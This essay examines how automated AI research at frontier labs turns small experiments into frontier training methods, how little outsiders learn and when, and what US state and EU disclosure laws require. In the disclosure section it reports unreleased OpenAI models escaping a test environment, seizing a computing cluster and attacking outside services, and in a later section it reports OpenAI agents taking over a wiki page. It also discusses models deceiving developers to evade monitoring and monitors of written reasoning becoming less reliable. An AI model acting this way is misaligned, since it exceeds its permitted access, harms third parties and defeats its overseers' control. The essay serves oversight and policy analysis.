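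Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

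A steady pace could mean that agents have made the inexpensive parts of research much faster while compute or human decisions still hold back the rest. It could also mean that the extra small experiments aren't finding much. DeepMind's totals don't show which explanation is right. A lab would want its small experiments to predict large runs better in the first case, but it might move more of its agents' work to larger models in the second.

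OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It wants that system to work under human supervision, so people could still decide which experiments to scale up, even if agents propose all of them.

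## What outsiders learn about new methods, and when

Testing a new method on small models first helps safety researchers outside a lab only if they hear about the method before it reaches a frontier model. They had years of notice for some older methods, but have had months at best for recent ones. OpenAI announced its reasoning method only when it released a model that used it.

### Four methods and their dates

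Of these methods, mixture of experts was public for the longest time before a leading lab confirmed using it in a flagship model. Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version for LSTMs in January 2017, and by December 2021 researchers at Meta had trained mixture-of-experts models of their own. Google built research models with over a trillion parameters this way in 2021, but the first flagship confirmed to use the method was Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024. According to earlier press reports, GPT-4, released in March 2023, also used it, but OpenAI didn't confirm this. The method therefore probably reached a flagship in less than the seven years between Google's paper and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

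Shazeer published multi-query attention in November 2019. About two and a half years later, in April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that used it. Josephson also lists StarCoder and Falcon, two open models released in May 2023 by groups outside the leading labs.

A more recent example is manifold-constrained hyper-connections, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running record for each token. Hyper-connections keep several copies of that record and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. But if the mixing amplifies a signal by 10% at each layer, the signal grows about 335-fold over 61 layers. DeepSeek's version prevents this by restricting the mixing matrix to non-negative numbers that add up to 1 in every row and column.

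DeepSeek published the idea at the start of 2026 and then used it in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Outsiders were building on the idea before the large model came out. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites a variant from March by Liu, Zhang and Li.

| Method | First small-model publication | First known use in a leading model | Early outside replication or reuse |
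|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | February 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | December 2021 (Meta) |
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | April 2022 (PaLM) | May 2023 (StarCoder, Falcon) |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | February 2024 (one algorithm, at 7 billion parameters) | September 2024 (o1) | January 2025 |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | Start of 2026 | By June 2026 (DeepSeek-V4) | March 2026 |

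DeepSeek-V4 barely belongs in the third column. Its pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP by the six-operations rule, a fiftieth of the compute for Grok 4. DeepSeek estimates that the model trails the best models in reasoning by three to six months.

The table also makes the labs look more open than they are, because it can include only methods that somebody disclosed.

### Reasoning models reversed the order

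On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. On a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said that the improvement came from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that performance rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It didn't disclose the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or any small-scale tests. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

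DeepSeek published a working method four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A pretrained model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program gave each attempt a reward. The GRPO algorithm then compared the attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. (The real rewards also included a part for correct formatting.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

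DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, and the model made more than 5 million attempts in total. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, about the same as o1's earlier score.

This was a large experiment, starting from a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also released smaller models, but it had trained those to imitate the large one. Other people ran the small experiments. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle, using a 3-billion-parameter model and less than $30 of compute. The method later became ordinary enough to be a Stanford assignment, which Si and colleagues borrowed for their automated researcher.

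Outsiders got a small version of this kind of training about four months after its first known use in a frontier model. By then o1 was already on sale, so they couldn't have used the small version to find out in advance how the training affects a model's honesty or refusals.

DeepSeek had published one ingredient, the training algorithm GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Outsiders could have studied it then, but it was one of many training algorithms, and they had no way to know that methods of this kind would soon matter so much. They still don't know whether OpenAI used anything like it.

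### What the closed labs publish

Apart from what the law makes them disclose, labs choose what to publish, and the leading ones have become more selective.

The best-documented change is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had begun vetting papers more strictly. The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the rules as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The rules made it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or could expose weaknesses in the company's products. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some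 papers altogether, including ones with sensitive details about its Gemini models.

DeepMind responded at the time that it remained committed to publishing. But in January 2026 its founder, Demis Hassabis, told the news site Semafor that some work could no longer be shared as openly because of commercial pressure, which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

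Anthropic has a different reason for secrecy. Its *Core views on AI safety* explains that the company generally doesn't publish work that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in the field. It does publish a lot of safety research. The policy is coherent, but it keeps new methods for improving capabilities from outside safety researchers as well as from rivals.

OpenAI has promised to keep reporting its progress towards AI that improves itself, while protecting security and proprietary information. So far it has reported totals like those described earlier, which don't show what any single experiment tested.

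Counts of papers show a milder retreat than one might expect from these policies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell by 14%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences up to 2024, finds that the share of papers with an industry author also fell after peaking between 2018 and 2021, but that companies documented their methods better in the papers they still published. One explanation it offers is that companies now release code and data mainly when these no longer give them an edge.

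If so, paper counts are poor evidence about the methods that matter here, because a lab could publish as many papers as ever while holding back the few ideas that went into its next model.

### What open-weight developers publish

When a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can learn its architecture, because the code needed to run the model contains it. This is how Raschka could count the attention layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model, so the optimizer, training data and rewards remain secret unless the developer describes them.

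*DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of layers, the peak learning rates for both models in the series, the batch sizes, the order in which training moved to longer texts, and which parts of the network used the Muon optimizer. It is much vaguer about data. It says that DeepSeek trained on over 32 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and long documents, but not in what proportions. This is a big omission, because Patel and Han found that newer data gave a larger gain than newer designs in their small runs.

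The report also includes lessons from large runs that outsiders could hardly learn any other way. The loss kept jumping during training, and going back to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the assignment of tokens to experts seemed to make worse. It found two remedies, one of which stops the part of the network that assigns tokens from updating in step with the rest. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why the remedies work.

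*DeepSeek-R1* contains a similar detail about clipping, the limit that Si and colleagues' agents removed from GRPO in their best small-model recipe. DeepSeek found the setting crucial in its large model because a tight limit kept the model from learning from many of its tokens, while a loose one could make training unstable.

Open-weight developers are less consistent about publishing their small-scale tests. The flagship report for DeepSeek-V4 presents the finished design, its training and its scores, but has no section on small-scale tests. For more on hyper-connections, it refers readers to a separate paper, which compares models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Moonshot also published its small-scale tests of Kimi Delta Attention in a separate paper. Each of these papers covers a single successful idea, and neither company has published a full list of the ideas it tried and dropped.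 Such a list would be the most useful record for judging how well small runs predict large ones.

### Why secrecy would leak

A lab that kept its small runs secret couldn't stop others from running the same experiments, because outsiders can afford small runs and have research agents too.

A university group with a hundred H100s could use small models to test 9,000 ideas supplied by its agents. A test of 10^19 FLOP takes about seven chip-hours, so testing every idea once takes 63,000 chip-hours, or 26 days. If each later round keeps the best tenth of the ideas and tests them with ten times the compute, every round takes 26 days, and the fourth tests nine finalists at 10^22 FLOP each. The whole search takes three and a half months and costs about $500,000 at $2 a chip-hour, leaving out tuning and the cost of running the agents. A group that could afford this would have a fair chance of finding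 any large improvement that shows up in small models, as long as its agents had thought of it.

That last condition is hard to meet now, given how poorly agents did at inventing a method in Owen and Bye's test. Outsiders are more likely to rediscover a new combination of known methods than a new kind of method.

Knowing that a method works helps outsiders a lot. OpenAI kept o1's method secret but revealed that reinforcement learning on long reasoning gave large gains, so every other lab knew where to look. DeepSeek's recipe turned out to be simple. This episode is probably the strongest evidence that secrecy fails quickly for methods whose results are public, although DeepSeek may have been close to its recipe before OpenAI's announcement.

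Researchers also take their knowledge of methods with them when they change employers. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan, who cites the data company Zeki. Noam Shazeer, who worked on the first two methods in the table, left Google for OpenAI in June. When Albergotti has asked staff at top labs whether secrecy slows progress, they tend to answer that people move between labs so fast that the research might as well be published.

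Hassabis thinks the pullback from open research slows the field. Some companies also try to delay the leak of methods to rivals through departing staff. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind barred some departing staff from joining rivals for months, and some senior researchers for a year on paid leave, which is longer than the nine months between Moonshot's attention paper and K3.

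Job changes spread methods between labs much more than they inform the public. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI takes ideas from one closed company to another, and university safety researchers learn nothing unless someone publishes those ideas.

Automation could further reduce what outsiders learn from departing employees. An employee who finds a new training method understands it thoroughly and may take that knowledge to another company. If agents find hundreds of small improvements a month, the staff may know only the summaries and could pass on less detail when they leave.

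### Why outsiders would still be behind

The university group in the example has nine finalists, but it doesn't learn which, if any, the lab has adopted. The lab might have started from different ideas, or found that the best of the nine failed in a larger model. Safety researchers would have to study all nine, and the mechanism the lab uses might still be one they never thought of.

Labs also adopt many improvements at once. In a passage that Josephson quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that every frontier company regularly finds changes that act like extra compute, often multiplying it by about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and once in a while by 10. Ten changes of 1.2 each combine to a factor of about 6.2. Outsiders might notice the effect of a single tenfold change on the quality of a finished model and work out its cause, but they have little chance of identifying ten small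 changes.

The size of a capability gain is a poor guide to which changes need study. Safety researchers may not worry much about small changes, such as a slightly better learning-rate schedule, which is unlikely to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. But changing what the model is rewarded for could improve its capability modestly and still have a large effect on its behaviour.

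The university's budget keeps all four rounds of its search at or below 10^22 FLOP. If a method first works at a hundredth of frontier compute, which the lab would still call small, outsiders with that budget could neither find the result nor check it.

The lab is much faster, too. Its 100,000 chips give it a thousand times the university's compute, so it could in principle finish the same four rounds in a few hours. Its agents may also be better than any the university can buy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, uses more than two dozen sources to report on powerful models that the two companies have not released. According to Parekh's summary of that report in *AI* (2026), people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

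Outsiders learned from the o1 announcement that reasoning models existed, and although it came late, it gave DeepSeek a hint. If labs use new methods only in internal models, they won't have to announce anything, and outside developers can no longer count on getting even a late hint like that.

### How long the interval could be

How soon after discovery a new method is used in frontier models depends heavily on which stage of training it changes. Developers can apply a post-training change to an existing model, but they normally have to wait for the next large run to use a pretraining change.

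The timeline below is invented, but it uses realistic run lengths. It assumes the lab starts a new pretraining run every six months, so a finished idea waits an average of three months for the next one. A run with as much compute as Grok 4's takes 73 days on 200,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, and post-training adds two weeks. The largest test of the post-training change is the 5-billion-token reinforcement learning run in the earlier cost table, which uses a K3-sized model and takes about five hours on 600 chips. The full post-training run takes a week.

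| Step | Post-training change | Pretraining change |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds the change in a small model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The change passes repeated small tests | Day 1 | Day 7 |
| The change passes its largest test | Day 2 | Day 21 |
| The lab starts a frontier run that includes it | Day 3 | Day 112 |
| Staff begin to use the new model | Day 10 | Day 199 |

If people did the testing and took ten times as long, the post-training change would reach the frontier model after 37 days instead of 10, and the pretraining change after about 390 days instead of 199. If the agents became another ten times faster, the 10 and 199 days would fall only to about 7 and 180, because nearly all the remaining time is training and waiting.

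Faster research alone wouldn't eliminate the warning time for pretraining changes. In six months, outsiders can rebuild a mechanism in small models and run several safety studies. In ten days, they can reproduce a simple recipe, as the Berkeley group showed, but they would hardly have time to find out how it affects a model's behaviour and persuade a lab to act on what they found.

All of this assumes that the lab publishes on day 0. Under a six-month embargo from the day of discovery, the paper would come out around day 183. That is 16 days before staff begin to use the model with the pretraining change, and almost six months after they begin to use the one with the post-training change.

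Real labs may be slower than the first column suggests. OpenAI says that before researchers can integrate an idea into a core training run, they have to design the change, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, and catch bugs and unsafe behaviour. A failure at any step delays the rest. OpenAI also reports that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A lab might prefer to collect changes for a month and add them together, which would give its own safety staff more time with each one.

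The delays in the second column could also get shorter. A lab might start large runs more often, or use the grafting methods described earlier to put new layers into a saved copy of its current model. If the graft succeeded, the lab would skip the three-month wait and most of the 73-day run, and the change in architecture would reach the frontier model in weeks.

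## What disclosure rules reveal about experiments inside labs

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI companies to disclose some facts about their most capable models, including some models that only their own staff use. None of these laws requires a lab to tell anyone about a training method it has tried only on small models. Once the lab uses the method in a frontier model, regulators may hear about that model's risks, but only the EU's regulator has a clear right to ask how the lab trained it.

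To see how the rules would work, suppose an automated researcher finds a new training method on a model with 100 million parameters, and the lab uses it on its flagship model a month later. If the small model trains on 2 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, the run takes 6 × 100 million × 2 billion = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at 40% of peak speed finishes it in about 50 minutes, for less than $2.

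### The small run and the legal thresholds

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of California's law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

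The EU's AI Act covers smaller models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose, and 10^25 FLOP as the threshold above which the law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Threshold divided by the example run | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 83 million | January 2026 |
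| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | 83 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | 83 million | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | 83,000 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 8.3 million | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the California date, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois dates. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

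The example run is far below all of these thresholds. A thousand runs like it wouldn't reach them either, because the thresholds apply to each model separately.

A much larger experiment could still fall outside the American laws. A run with a hundredth of Grok 4's compute takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a twentieth of the state threshold and half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the state threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, a run with a hundredth of the frontier's compute will reach it once the largest training run uses 20 times as much compute as Grok 4's. At fivefold growth a year, that takes just under two years from Grok 4. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But California's Department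 of Technology has to recommend every year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the definition, so the threshold may rise.

European law probably wouldn't cover the small run even if it were larger. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to the text in AGORA. Under *Recital 97*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, models used only for research or prototyping before that point also don't count as general-purpose models. Small tests also normally happen before a model's life begins under the Commission's guidelines, which put that "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

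The AI Act could cover an automated researcher but not the small model it used to find a method. Under Recital 25, an AI system used for research is still subject to the Act unless its developer built it solely for scientific research.

Compute thresholds can also miss capable models trained with more efficient methods. If the new method had a compute-equivalent gain of 10, a lab could use 10^25 FLOP to match an older model that took 10^26, and the new model would fall outside all three state laws. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, but only if the Commission knows how capable the model is.

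### When the lab adopts the method

After a month, the method is in a model large enough for all these laws. They require the following disclosures.

| Rule | What the public sees | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, report on each released model | Summaries of internal-use risks every three months, serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York | The same | The same summaries, incidents within 72 hours |
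| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same summaries, incidents within 72 hours |
| EU, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request |
| EU, systemic risk | The same | Also notice within two weeks of reaching or expecting to reach the threshold, and serious incidents |

The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency in Illinois. In the EU, they go to the Commission and its AI Office.

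If the lab first gives the new flagship only to its own staff, the state laws don't yet require it to publish a report, because a lab "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The lab must still send officials a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The laws don't list what the summary must contain, so a lab could report that the risk was still acceptable and leave out the new training method.

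The summaries would also usually come too late in this example. Even if they had to name new methods, a summary sent every three months would arrive in the month between discovery and adoption only about a third of the time. The laws also allow other reasonable schedules, which need official approval in New York and Illinois but not in California.

In New York and California, a lab that releases a model must publish a report with details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical reports. Neither state requires a lab to disclose how it trained the model, and a lab can redact trade secrets from what it publishes.

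Incident reports could reveal more, because labs must report a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the new method made a mid-sized experimental model behave like this, safety researchers would badly want to know, but California and Illinois only encourage labs to report it.

Disclosure rules may not cover even a serious incident involving a large model. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its failure to contain them.

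Employees could also report dangerous experiments. California protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. The definition of catastrophic risk used for this protection covers any "foundation model", not just those above 10^26 FLOP, so a report could concern a smaller experiment. But an ordinary researcher who noticed a new method might not be protected, and a promising result in a tiny model is hardly a specific and substantial danger. If AI agents ran the experiment, perhaps no employee would understand it well enough to be concerned.

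### Where the rules reach further

The EU's documentation duty comes closest to what safety researchers need. A provider must keep an up-to-date description of the model's architecture, training process, data and compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. If the flagship model is on the EU market, the office could ask for this description and find the new method in it.

The office gets this information only if it asks, though, and it has no duty to share it with outside researchers. Also, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market only in certain cases, such as when the model is essential to a service the company sells. A lab could argue that a model it uses only for AI research isn't essential to such a service.

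The EU also has a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before they put it on the market. That report would be a natural place to explain a training method that had changed the risks, but companies send it just before release rather than after the first small test.

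Illinois will give outsiders the deepest access to a lab's records. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The lab may require auditors to read the material on its premises, take no copies and keep it confidential. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result.

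These auditors check whether the lab has followed its published framework and the law's other transparency rules. They don't look for new methods. But a lab could promise in its framework to test every new training method for safety effects before using it on a frontier model. An auditor could then ask for the test records, and Illinois would have a reason to look at small experiments. California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework. No state requires this promise, and a lab that makes it takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids.

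New York's office can add reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask large developers to describe major changes in how they train their frontier models. A rule covering the original 100-million-parameter run would be harder to defend, because the act applies only to frontier models.

### What labs disclose by choice

In September 2026, OpenAI went further than the law by arguing that it and other companies should be required to "publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself. In a discussion of OpenAI's data on this progress, a member of its team warned that, by default, only people inside a few labs would see such progress, and asked other companies to publish too.

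The figures discussed so far are totals, so the example run would count as one experiment even if its new method were the most important discovery of the year. Anthropic has published similar aggregate rates, such as the share of its code that Claude writes and how often Claude succeeds at a task. These figures are useful for judging whether research is speeding up, but a safety researcher can't use them to decide what to study.

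Because OpenAI also wants to protect proprietary information, a legal duty to track progress, on its terms, might leave out new training methods altogether.

Voluntary disclosure has missed incidents too. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it. Kahn also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

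### Proposals for more access

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that governments should prepare the option to control its speed.

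The Institute for Progress examined these claims and found evidence for rapid automation, but less evidence on how much that would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It also found the word "pacing" vague and proposed its own version, which would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to practical uses of existing AI.

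A policy like this needs information about what happens inside labs, and the institute lists much of what companies would publish. They would report how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to experiments designed by people, how quickly they make discoveries, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They would also break down their progress by source, such as pretraining, post-training, better algorithms and better data.

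Most of this information would still be totals. In the example, outsiders might see that post-training's contribution jumped after the lab adopted the new method. They would know more than they do now, because they could tell that something had changed and roughly where to look, but they wouldn't know what the method was. They would also see the jump only after the flagship model had improved.

The institute doesn't want to make these disclosures compulsory. It would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that set out how a model should behave. It supports the relevant transparency provisions of several bills in Congress. One of these bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially accelerate AI research. This requirement would cover a sufficiently capable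 automated researcher, but not necessarily the methods it discovers.

Another of the institute's recommendations would do more for early testing. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, to have at least $84 million a year and to place some of its staff inside frontier labs. Those staff would follow major research projects and internal deployments, and CAISI could pay for safety work at the labs. The institute had earlier proposed a staff of 184.

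Even a much larger staff couldn't examine every small experiment. If a lab's agents screened 9,000 ideas a month and CAISI had five people there, each person would have to check about 80 ideas every working day. It would be more practical for the lab to notify them when an idea had passed its small tests and was about to go into a much larger model. If nine ideas a month got that far, each person would have about two to check.

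### Secrecy, security and dangerous methods

Companies have a good commercial argument against publishing new methods. A rival could repeat the example run for less than $2, so the lab would lose most of its advantage as soon as it published the method. The Institute for Progress replies that leading companies in the US and China probably already understand much of the general science, and that the public interest in knowing how far automation has gone outweighs the commercial harm. That is a reasonable answer for scaling trends and shares of compute, but not for a method that only one lab has. The institute accepts that some breakthroughs may not be suitable to publish.

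Even if nothing is published, every additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. The institute itself expects labs' internal discoveries to become more valuable to foreign spies and rival companies as research is automated. The Illinois rules on reading documents on site would reduce this risk, and testers often don't need a copy of the flagship model's weights. Some risk would remain, but labs already accept it when they give hundreds of employees access to the same research.

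Publishing could also spread dangerous methods. If a method made training ten times more efficient, groups that could previously afford only a tenth of a frontier run could build much more capable models, and nobody could retract the method once it was public. Even if such methods would leak anyway, a delay of six months could give developers time to prepare safeguards, so this objection is strong for methods with large gains.

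All three objections are much weaker against confidential access for safety testers. The testers need to know how the method works, but they can do their job without the public knowing. In the example, a 100-million-parameter model would be too limited to show whether the method weakens refusals, so the lab would have to let them try it on a larger one. If the method works in post-training, they could apply it to an 8-billion-parameter model for 1 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, which takes about 45 H100-hours at eight operations per parameter per token. They could run the old method as well for comparison, finish both runs in a day on a few chips, and spend the rest of the month studying the results.

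They might test, for example, whether the method makes a model's written reasoning less honest. According to Kahn, Pachocki warns that monitors that read this reasoning are becoming less reliable. A training method that made the problem worse would be far easier to change before the lab built its flagship model around it.

If testers get confidential access and can't publish a method, other scientists can't check their work, and a lab could ignore a warning that nobody else sees. Testers would therefore need the right to take a serious warning to a regulator and to publish their conclusions without the details of the method. Similarly, for the audits it requires, Illinois already makes labs publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

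Governments deciding whether to slow automated research need public support, and voters can't judge evidence that only a few testers have seen. Published totals would help with that decision, even though they don't identify methods. Confidential access could be enough for the narrower question of whether a new method undermines safety training.

Labs could let testers study even an unreleased frontier model without waiting for a new law. All three state laws exclude access given mainly for evaluation from their definitions of deployment, so a lab wouldn't have to publish a report on the model.
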